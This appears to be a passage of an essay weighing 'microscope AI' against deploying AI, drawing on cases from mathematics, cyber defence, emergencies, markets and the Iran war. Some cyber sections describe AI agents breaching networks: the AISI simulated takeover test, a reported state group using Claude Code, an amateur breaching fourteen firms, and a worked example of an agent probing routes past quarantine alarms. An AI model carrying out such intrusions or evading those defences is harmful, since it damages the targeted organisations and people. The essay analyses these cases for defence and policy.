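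People don't have to study a model in every round of experiments, however. Statisticians have long had methods for choosing the next experiment from the results so far, and these can run as ordinary software. Researchers could use microscope AI once, to learn which ingredients are likely to matter, and then let such a program vary the amounts. This should work well for tuning a recipe, but it would work badly if a later round produced a result that made no sense, since someone would then need a new idea.

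Robots also speed up only some of the work. A machine can fill thousands of tubes overnight, but a cell that divides once a day will still take a day to divide, and nobody has found a way to learn in a month what a drug does to people over ten years. People disagree about how long such limits will last. Amodei thinks many of them can gradually be overcome with intelligence, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace work on live animals. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a repost of his essay, thinks he is still too cautious and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these limits are unavoidable. As AI removes more of them, a period of human study will account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

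### Mathematics without experiments

Mathematics rarely has to wait for experiments, and it is an example of AI moving ahead of human understanding. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

Mathematicians can't absorb results at this rate, and their institutions have started to react. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. The conference received about 800 submissions in earlier years, but its public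 list for 2027 showed 1,665 by November 2026.

If results arrive faster than people can understand them, the delay grows. Suppose AI produces 60 important results a year and mathematicians can understand 20. After three years, 120 results are waiting, and the newest will wait another six years unless someone moves it up the queue. A rule against using results before people understand them would therefore impose longer delays every year.

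Microscope AI would do worse still, because a model that only predicts wouldn't have searched for these proofs. Mathematicians would have to study the model for promising ideas and then find the proofs themselves. The comparison between one week and 53 is therefore too favorable to microscope AI, since it assumes that the result already exists.

How much this matters depends on what people want from mathematics. Few theorems are needed by a deadline, and much of the value of a proof is in the ideas that mathematicians take from it and use elsewhere. If they never understand the proof, they don't get those ideas, however early it arrives. A slower method that gives them the ideas could be better for mathematics as a human activity. Some results do matter immediately, such as an AI-found attack on a widely used code.

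Other results are useful before anyone understands them. Suppose an AI system writes a faster algorithm for planning delivery routes, along with a computer-checked proof that it always finds the shortest route. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a delivery company would have to check the specification but not the proof. The company could start using the algorithm the next day. Waiting a year to understand it would lose a year of fuel savings and add very little safety.

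A strict form of microscope AI would forbid this, because someone is using an answer the model produced. The proof itself seems to pose too little risk to justify the ban, but the model might be dangerous to train or run even if every proof it writes is correct, because a model good enough to find such proofs has learned to search. That danger depends on how well the developers contain the model, not on whether the delivery company understands the algorithm.

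### What waiting costs

Delaying research can do harm even when the research can wait. Suppose a new drug would prevent 40,000 deaths a year, and six months of study delays it by six months. About 20,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived, whether the programme took ten years or one. The reassuring figure of 5 percent compares the delay with the length of a ten-year programme, so it is a poor measure of the harm to patients.

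Developing a drug like this isn't time-critical in the sense used here, because the drug keeps most of its value if it arrives late. It will still save 40,000 people a year. The loss from delay is steady and moderate compared with the drug's total benefit, whereas stopping a cyberattack an hour too late may bring no benefit at all. Microscope AI can therefore be sufficient for medicine, in that it eventually delivers the cure, even if many people die because of the delay.

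Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. Suppose the alternative is to let a powerful AI agent do the research, with some chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. If waiting leads to 20,000 deaths, it is still better on a simple count of lives when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 400,000. Many people who worry about AI would put the risk from a powerful, poorly understood agent far higher than that. But if relying on microscope AI held back all of medicine and led to 8 million deaths, the chance would have to be above 1 in 1,000. Estimates of the danger differ by much more than these two thresholds do, so this calculation is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

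It also assumes that waiting removes the danger, which isn't true if only one developer waits. If other companies let their agents do medical research, patients may get the drug from them, in which case few people will die because of the delay. But the delay also does little to reduce the risk, because the other companies' agents are already running.

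## Cyber defence: what must be decided during an attack?

Cyber defenders do much of their work before or after an attack. They find and repair flaws in software, detect and contain intruders who get in anyway, and restore whatever the intruders damaged. Of all the work people might want from AI, fending off an attack in progress looks like the worst fit for microscope AI, because a hospital with an intruder in its network can't wait six months, as medical research usually can.

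| Stage | Time available | What defenders need to know | Can they prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | Months or years, but only hours once attackers learn of a flaw | Where the flaw is and how to close it | Yes, if they find it first |
| Detecting and containing an intruder | Seconds to hours | What the intruder is doing and what to cut off | Mostly, for known methods |
| Recovering | Days or weeks | What the intruder changed and which backups are clean | They can prepare the backups, but not the facts about this attack |

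Only in the second row is the deadline nearly always shorter than the comprehension delay.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

AI models have become very good at finding security flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

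DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to know if AI could also repair flaws. In its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws in large open-source programs without human help. DARPA announced that in the final the systems together found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote repairs for 11. A repair took about 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

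Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet got worse results from a harder test in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, where they had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws in real software. They counted a repair as a success only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Some repairs blocked one way of exploiting the flaw but left another open, and some passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was, for the time being, more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. More capable models have come out since, but a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source program) still has good reason to check an AI-written repair before releasing it.

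Meanwhile, the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but defenders can't tell in advance which ones.

### More flaws than people can repair

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of this work. On 2 November they were:

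| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

People are the bottleneck at two stages, checking the findings and then repairing the software. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and has started sending some reports to maintainers unchecked. These make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports.

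The best-known criticism of the project uses a lower number of repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares these with another 4,866 that maintainers have been told about. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are only the entries with the status "fixed". The 629 figure is probably the better count because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

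The backlog is large on either count. In May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and repaired 97 flaws, totals that also appeared on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). Over the next 164 days, they received about 21 new reports a day and repaired about three flaws a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open, even if no more arrived.

Many of those reports may describe nothing worth fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, went through 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, but someone still had to read them. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because so many are coming in. Cornelißen, whose own much smaller search has reported 120 flaws, says maintainers have fixed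 80 percent of them because his team verifies each one before reporting it. He is describing his own business, but the explanation is plausible.

This is the same kind of problem as the bank's ten million payment records. Each repair can usually wait a little, but there are too many for the available maintainers, so money to hire more would help a lot. Faster discovery helps less, because an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it until defenders repair it.

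### The PHP emergency

A software repair that can usually wait becomes urgent when news of the flaw spreads. This happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in the language during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The flaws could let an outsider run programs on a web server without a password.

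The PHP team planned to release fixes for the security flaws on Thursday 22 October. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes how news of the flaws leaked on the 20th. An anonymous post appeared on a technology forum and soon vanished, but people had already shared screenshots. Then a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The team released the fixes a day early.

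Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and reports that mass activity began shortly after their release. Accounts of the damage conflict. On 26 October, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no reports of mass exploitation. Nine days later, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit ravaging servers. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the security world had overreacted.

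Faster understanding would have helped up to a point. Ferreira reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years, so in the terms used earlier *N* was at least two years, which is long enough for a very slow study. But they may not have known how dangerous it was. Daubois describes it as an out-of-memory error that researchers turned into a way of taking control. If maintainers had been able to learn which harmless-looking errors can become dangerous, they might have prioritised this one long before October.

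On the day, most people lacked practical information rather than understanding. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent it working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch, and how to tell whether it had been installed. A company with an up-to-date list of its software and automatic updates could have skipped most of that work. Rumours made things worse. Daubois says they were right about the severity but got most of the details wrong and left out the stopgap that worked. An AI system answering operators' questions that day might have repeated the rumours or corrected them, depending on its sources.

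Many operators are slow to patch even the flaws they know about. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and Infosecurity Magazine reported the same month that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the financial firm Moody's.

### How fast an intruder moves

Once an intruder is inside a network, the usual measure of urgency is breakout time, the time between first gaining access and reaching another machine or an account with greater privileges. It matters because an intruder who controls one office computer can do limited damage, but one who reaches the central servers may be able to lock every file in the organisation.

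The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. The fastest it saw was 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes. Admin By Request's *Beating the 29-Minute Clock* gives the average for 2018 as over four and a half hours. Both companies sell defences, so they benefit if customers believe attackers are getting faster. CrowdStrike's averages also come from intrusions it tracked itself, which may not be typical.

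Independent measurements would be better, but there are few. Hutchins (2026), in *Machine Speed is a lie*, looked for a reliable comparison of breakout times for AI-run and human attacks and found none. He cites an official test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model tried to take over a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute gave no timings, so the test is evidence of how capable such attackers are, but not of how fast they are.

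Even if the true average is four times CrowdStrike's figure, or about two hours, that isn't enough time to study a model from scratch. In 2025 researchers needed a few hours to trace how a model handled one short prompt. In 27 seconds, a person could barely read the alert.

### Old defences against fast attacks

Hutchins thinks this kind of speed is not new. He is the security researcher who in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. He argues that attackers automated their work decades before generative AI, and that well-known preventive measures stop even the fastest attacks.

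In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 65,536 in 2 minutes and 16 seconds. The worm slowed down as it ran out of vulnerable machines to infect, but it still reached almost all of them within ten minutes. A language model is slow by comparison. Hutchins reckons that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

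He also argues that CrowdStrike's own graph undermines its explanation. Average breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so something other than generative AI must have started the trend.

The SQL Slammer worm spread too fast for anyone to stop it by thinking quickly, so Hutchins wants defences that don't depend on speed. Intruders often collect passwords from the first computer they control and use them to enter others. Windows can keep those passwords in a protected area that the intruder can't read. Organisations can give every machine a different administrator password, stop office computers from connecting directly to each other, and limit each account to what its owner needs. None of these measures requires AI, and they work however fast an attack moves because defenders don't have to react in time.

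For intruders who get past these barriers, he recommends automatic quarantine. Some alerts, such as those for password theft, are almost never false alarms, so software can disconnect the computer and lock the account at once. People can reverse a mistaken quarantine later, unlike a ransom attack. In many organisations, though, an analyst checks the alert, other departments discuss it, and then someone acts, which can take days. An AI system that checks alerts in a millisecond won't save the network if acting on them takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29.

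His argument helps the case for microscope AI, although he doesn't discuss it. The decision that matters during a typical attack is how much disruption to accept, and managers can make it months beforehand. But his argument also leaves little for microscope AI to do, since engineers already understand these measures and the problem is that many organisations haven't installed them.

### Attackers that adapt

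A worm repeats the steps its author wrote. SQL Slammer was extremely fast, but a machine with the right update was permanently safe from it. An AI agent can choose its next step based on what it finds, as a human intruder does, so we can't tell from the history of worms how effective fixed defences will be against it.

*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, accepts Hutchins's remedies but not his evidence. Hutchins trusts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses its claim, in the same press release, that attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89 percent. His starting date is also too late, because programmers could already use GitHub Copilot and GPT-3 in 2021. And his belief that few attackers use generative AI rests on observations of criminal operations that nobody else can inspect.

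flyingpenguin mentions two cases that Hutchins leaves out. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state group had used its Claude Code agent against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. No outsider has corroborated that account. The other case is more convincing because the security group OALABS published the full session logs. An amateur with ordinary subscriptions to AI coding agents breached at least fourteen companies, giving only very brief instructions. The agents must have worked out many of the steps for themselves, because the amateur couldn't have supplied them.

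Together with the British test, this is good evidence that agents can now work their way through a network and adapt to what they find, but weaker evidence that they can beat a prepared defender. The simulated network had no defenders or security products, and flyingpenguin doesn't say how well protected the fourteen companies were. Hutchins argues that the usual routes through a network vary so little that a simple script could follow them, in which case adapting doesn't help the attacker much. That is true of badly protected networks, but less so of well-protected ones.

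Suppose defenders have closed 38 of the 40 routes to a network's central servers. A worm that knows one route, chosen at random, has a 5 percent chance of getting through. An agent that keeps trying different routes will eventually get through, after about 13 failures on average. But if each failure has a 10 percent chance of triggering an automatic quarantine, the agent survives 13 failures only about a quarter of the time. The defenders can use this quarantine without understanding what the agent is planning, but they need alarms on the closed routes, and a patient agent may learn to set off fewer of them.

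Attackers can also exploit automatic defences. daily.dev summarises a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which a researcher faked the signs of an attack and caused Microsoft's automatic defences to disable every account on a network, including the administrators'. Microsoft advises keeping the feature on and adjusting it for different groups of devices. Defenders could also cap the number of accounts that software may lock before a person steps in, but an intruder who had taken over more accounts than the cap could keep using the rest until then.

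Joe Slowik of Dataminr, which sells threat alerts, thinks defenders have no choice but to use AI. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don’t Leverage AI are “Doomed to Fail”*, reports Slowik's example of a flaw that attackers exploited within hours, when a team without AI might have needed days to write a report on how to respond. But the AI in Slowik's account collects and summarises information, and people still make the decisions. If he is right, defenders need at least tool AI during an attack. This is more than microscope AI in the strict sense allows, but much less than an agent that controls the network.

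Hutchins guesses that if attackers did adopt sophisticated AI on a large scale, even security teams that rely on AI would be in trouble. An attacker's agent only has to find out whether each step worked, while a defender's has to sort through far more data, locate the intruder, and avoid shutting down anything important. Letting the most capable model respond to attacks may therefore help defenders less than they expect.

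### Recovering afterwards

Recovery allows more time. Suppose the intruder from the earlier example locks a hospital's patient records, and the hospital has a copy from the night before on a system the intruder couldn't reach. Staff work on paper for three days while technicians restore the copy, and the hospital loses less than a day of records. The hospital didn't need to understand much about the attack to make the copies or practise working on paper.

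Investigators need some new facts, such as when the intruder arrived, that they could not learn by studying a model trained the year before. If the intruder had been in the network for ten days before anyone noticed, the last ten daily backups may contain hidden programs that would let the attack start again. Spending an extra three hours to establish the arrival date adds little to a three-day recovery, though a three-hour delay would have been far too long during the break-in.

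Recovery doesn't help with theft, because no backup can make copied medical records private again. The hospital has to rely on what it did beforehand, such as encrypting the records and limiting how many each account can open.

### What an undeployed model could have taught defenders

In nearly all of these cases, people got their results by running a model rather than by studying what it had learned. Microscope AI might have made some of the same gains possible. It couldn't have done so for others, but time isn't always the reason.

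HAWK, a method for digital signatures, is a good test because nobody was using it yet, so there was no hurry. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, that would cut the work of breaking it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result.

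If finding the attack had taken a year instead of 60 hours, the outcome could have been just as good, provided that cryptographers found it before anyone relied on HAWK. So *E* + *U* could have been very long. But the attack, like the mathematical proofs in the previous section, probably wasn't already stored in the model. Cryptographers might have got ideas from a microscope, but they would have had to find the attack themselves. They had already looked for two years, so it is far from certain that they would have found it.

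Finding software flaws looks more promising at first. Hutchins describes AI flaw-finding as a hunt for variations on insecure patterns that researchers have documented over about 50 years. If that is all the AI does, people could study a model to get a sharper list of patterns, then write an ordinary program to search for them. Even if this program found only a tenth as many possible flaws as Anthropic's models did, it would find about 3,800, six times the number that maintainers have repaired.

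This has two problems. First, the models found flaws that pattern-based scanners had missed despite decades of use, so much of the models' skill may be hard to write down as rules. Second, a tenth of the flaws is enough only if it includes the ones that attackers find, and attackers are free to run the strongest model they can get. The repairs in DARPA's competition would be even harder to get from a microscope, because each one depended on the details of a particular program.

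The clearest benefit Anthropic reports during a live attack is at a bank, where it says Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A one-day delay on large transfers to new accounts might also have stopped the fraud without AI, but it would hold up honest customers too. A deployed model can tell some honest transfers from fraudulent ones, so the bank can delay fewer transfers.

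A hospital needs different quarantine rules for different machines. It can let software disconnect any office computer that shows signs of password theft, because a mistake would at worst interrupt someone's office work. It can't do that with the monitors in intensive care. If an intruder reaches those by an unforeseen route, someone has a few minutes to decide whether to disconnect the monitors or leave the intruder in place, and no study of a model would finish in time. The decision is much easier if the nurses have practised working without the monitors.

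## Emergencies and military crises: when speed helps and when it harms

Hospital staff can rehearse for the loss of their monitors because they know it might happen, and most emergency planning works the same way. How much people can do when an emergency comes depends on how much time they have, which is seconds for an earthquake and days for a hurricane. In a military crisis, the time available depends partly on what each side fears the other will do, and acting quickly can itself be dangerous.

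### Emergencies that last seconds

When lightning short-circuits a power line, the current can rise to many times its normal level and damage equipment. A protective relay monitors the line and triggers a switch that disconnects it, usually within about a tenth of a second. Nobody in a control room could react that fast, but engineers choose the relay's settings long before a fault occurs.

Earthquake alert systems have slightly more time, because an earthquake sends out weak, fast waves ahead of the slower ones that do most of the damage. The fast waves travel through rock at about 6 kilometres a second and the damaging ones at about 3.5. Suppose the nearest sensors are 12 kilometres from where an earthquake starts. The fast waves reach them after 2 seconds, and a computer takes another 4 to estimate the earthquake's size and send an alert. A city 100 kilometres away then has about 22 seconds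 before the damaging waves arrive, which is enough for lifts to stop at the nearest floor and for trains to start braking. A town 20 kilometres away gets no warning, because the damaging waves arrive before the alert.

Microscope AI could improve earthquake alert systems in the same way that it could improve the factory's shutdown program. If researchers found that a model recognised large earthquakes from some detail in the first second of shaking, engineers could add a check for that detail to the alert program.

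Trading halts are a good example of how such a response works in detail, because the rules are public and short. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for American investors, describes two kinds. One kind stops the whole market. Exchanges take the previous day's closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and calculate three levels below it. If the index closed at 6,000, the next day's levels are:

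| Fall in the index | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | All trading stops for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | The same |
| 20% | 4,800 | All trading stops for the rest of the day |

The other kind applies to individual shares. A computer calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, which for many large companies is 5 percent either way. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Because the band moves with the average, the rule limits how fast the price moves, but a share can still lose a third of its value in an afternoon if it falls gradually.

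Either kind of halt can work without anyone knowing why prices are falling. Exchanges stopped the whole market in this way on 9 March 2020, during the early spread of COVID, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The halt gave traders 15 minutes to think, but the bad news was real, and the index still ended the day more than 7 percent down.

### Hurricanes and the value of today's data

Forecasters usually see a hurricane coming several days ahead, so they have time to consult an AI model and discuss its output. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day of warning, since its three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier two-day ones.

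Conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there in early October, near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One correct forecast could be luck, but *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) finds that the model's predictions of storms' paths in 2026 had been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's own, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. People still make the final decisions, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

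Microscope AI can't provide any of this directly. The forecast comes from running the model on the latest atmospheric measurements, and a model that people only study never receives them. It may have learned a lot about how hurricanes behave in general, but not where this one will go.

General knowledge could still improve the forecast indirectly. Conventional forecasting programs calculate the weather from the laws of physics, so even people with strict rules against using AI can run them. Suppose researchers found that DeepMind's model relied heavily on winds over a stretch of ocean where few instruments measure them. The weather service could send aircraft there before the next storm and give the readings to the conventional program. It is hard to guess how much of the extra day this would recover, because the model's advantage might come from a few neglected measurements or from thousands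 of small patterns that nobody could write down.

General knowledge could also reduce the need for a better forecast. Suppose a county needs 60 hours to evacuate its coast, and officials won't order people to leave until the forecast is as accurate as older models were two days ahead. With the older models, they give the order 48 hours before the storm arrives, which is 12 hours too late. With DeepMind's model, they can give it 72 hours before. But if planners had studied a model trained on past evacuations and learned how to evacuate the coast in 45 hours, the older forecast would have given them enough time. In the terms used earlier, running the forecasting model makes *D* longer and studying a model in advance can make *A* shorter, so it makes sense for a county to do both.

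A mixed strategy that allows limited AI could provide both speed and safety in emergencies. A weather model, for example, only produces forecasts, and forecasters can compare each one with what the storm did. Banning such models would lead to deaths and prevent very little danger.

### What happened in the Flash Crash

In these emergencies, acting sooner is nearly always better. Financial markets provide the best-documented cases in which fast action made things worse.

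On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. By 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones index had fallen 3.9 percent, and it then lost another 573 points, or about 5.5 percent, in five minutes. These figures come from Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American markets.

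MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the findings of a joint investigation by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets. At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a large investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price or time.

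High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon started selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. A program that measured only volume could not distinguish this trading from demand. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, its sales target for the next minute is 9,000. If traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the target rises to 18,000, although no new buyers have arrived.

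At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, there were fewer sellers and more buyers, and the price soon began to recover. The halt, which someone had prepared beforehand, was enough to end the fall in that market, even though no person could have worked out what was wrong in five seconds. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

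Individual shares had a different problem. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Each pause made sense for the firm that used it, but so many firms stopped at the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, many of them at a penny or less, or at as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

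So pausing helped when everyone stopped and did harm when some firms stopped while others kept selling. Power grids can fail in a similar way. In August 2003, a relay in Ohio treated a heavy load as a fault and disconnected a major line. The power moved to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn. Each relay was protecting its own line as designed, but within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

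Even simple rules prepared in advance can be unsafe to rely on. The selling program's 9 percent rule was easy to understand, but the investment company evidently didn't foresee how it would interact with other people's programs, and examining the rule more closely wouldn't have revealed this. A microscope team that turns its findings into software should therefore simulate it alongside whatever else will be running, especially other automatic systems.

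The same company had once sold as many contracts over more than five hours, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. In 2010, the sale took 20 minutes. The comparison isn't perfect, because the market was under unusual strain on 6 May, but it suggests that selling more slowly would have done much less damage.

Regulators responded by preparing more trading halts in advance. In June 2010 they introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price changed by 10 percent in five minutes, and in September they extended it to more shares. According to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, the SEC approved the present price bands and changes to the market-wide halts on 31 May 2012. The older market-wide halts weren't triggered during the Flash Crash. Since the main indexes fell by about 9 percent or more that day, the present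 7 percent rule would almost certainly have stopped all trading.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software installation in the preceding days. The firm installed new software on seven of the eight computers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician forgot the eighth. That computer still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software's orders happened to switch the old code on, and a change made in 2005 had removed its ability to detect when an order was complete.

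Knight's computer repeatedly tried to fill 212 small customer orders, making over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Slow human judgement did badly here too. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building while technicians searched for the cause. The technicians guessed that the new software was responsible and removed it from the seven computers where it worked correctly. This switched on the old code on those computers too, which increased the losses.

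The technicians were trying to understand the problem while it was costing the firm about $10 million a minute. They would have done better to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. Knight already had a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted trades were accumulating, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate that morning, the account passed $2 million in about a second. If the limit had stopped orders automatically, the loss would probably have been tiny, and the technicians could have taken a week to find the forgotten computer.

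The people in charge at Knight were both too slow and too hasty, so critics of human oversight could fairly use the firm as an example. But the firm needed a crude stopping rule, which its engineers could have written in an afternoon, and a second person to check the installation, so a faster and cleverer AI agent wasn't the obvious remedy.

### The false alarm of 1983

Stopping is harder to recommend when an enemy may be about to attack. On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. A missile would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

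Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches either. By his own account, he put the chances that the alarm was false at about fifty-fifty.

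Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, so we don't know that a different report would have led to war. Other officers might also have doubted the alarm. But the alarm came during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and a system that passed every alarm straight to the missile forces would have been far more dangerous.

He also had no time to study anything that night. He was helped by his general knowledge of how a first strike would look and how unreliable new equipment can be. Microscope AI might supply more knowledge of this kind. If researchers had studied a model trained on years of satellite images and found that it confused certain clouds with rockets, the Soviet engineers could have corrected the warning system before it raised the alarm.

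A simple calculation shows when hesitation is the right policy. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *W* the harm from retaliating against an attack that isn't happening, and *F* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Provided that a short wait will reveal the truth, waiting is better when:

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *F*

At even odds, this means waiting whenever a mistaken war would be worse than a late response to a real attack. Suppose *W* is 100 and *F* is 20 because most of a country's missiles are on submarines that would survive a first strike. The country should then wait unless it is more than 83 percent sure that the attack is real. If the enemy could destroy all its missiles, *F* might be 300, and the country should wait only if it is less than 25 percent sure. A country can therefore give itself more time to decide by building forces that would survive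 a first strike, much as a computer network can have defences that work however fast an intruder moves.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI extensively in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

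On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed, which is a weaker claim than the headline makes. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by late November, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

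Even so, the pace of the campaign must have made careful checking harder. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs two hours to check that a building's recorded use is still correct, checking them all takes 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts working an eight-hour shift. More analysts or an earlier start would therefore have helped. A school doesn't move, and the side that chooses the day of an attack can check fixed targets in the months before it. Mobile missile launchers can't be checked that far ahead because they may be gone within the hour.

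Supporters of Maven argue that AI makes strikes more accurate as well as faster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of the system's early use in Somalia, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians and shows that the harm increased after the military introduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change for many reasons. But it is a good reason to doubt that faster targeting is safer by default.

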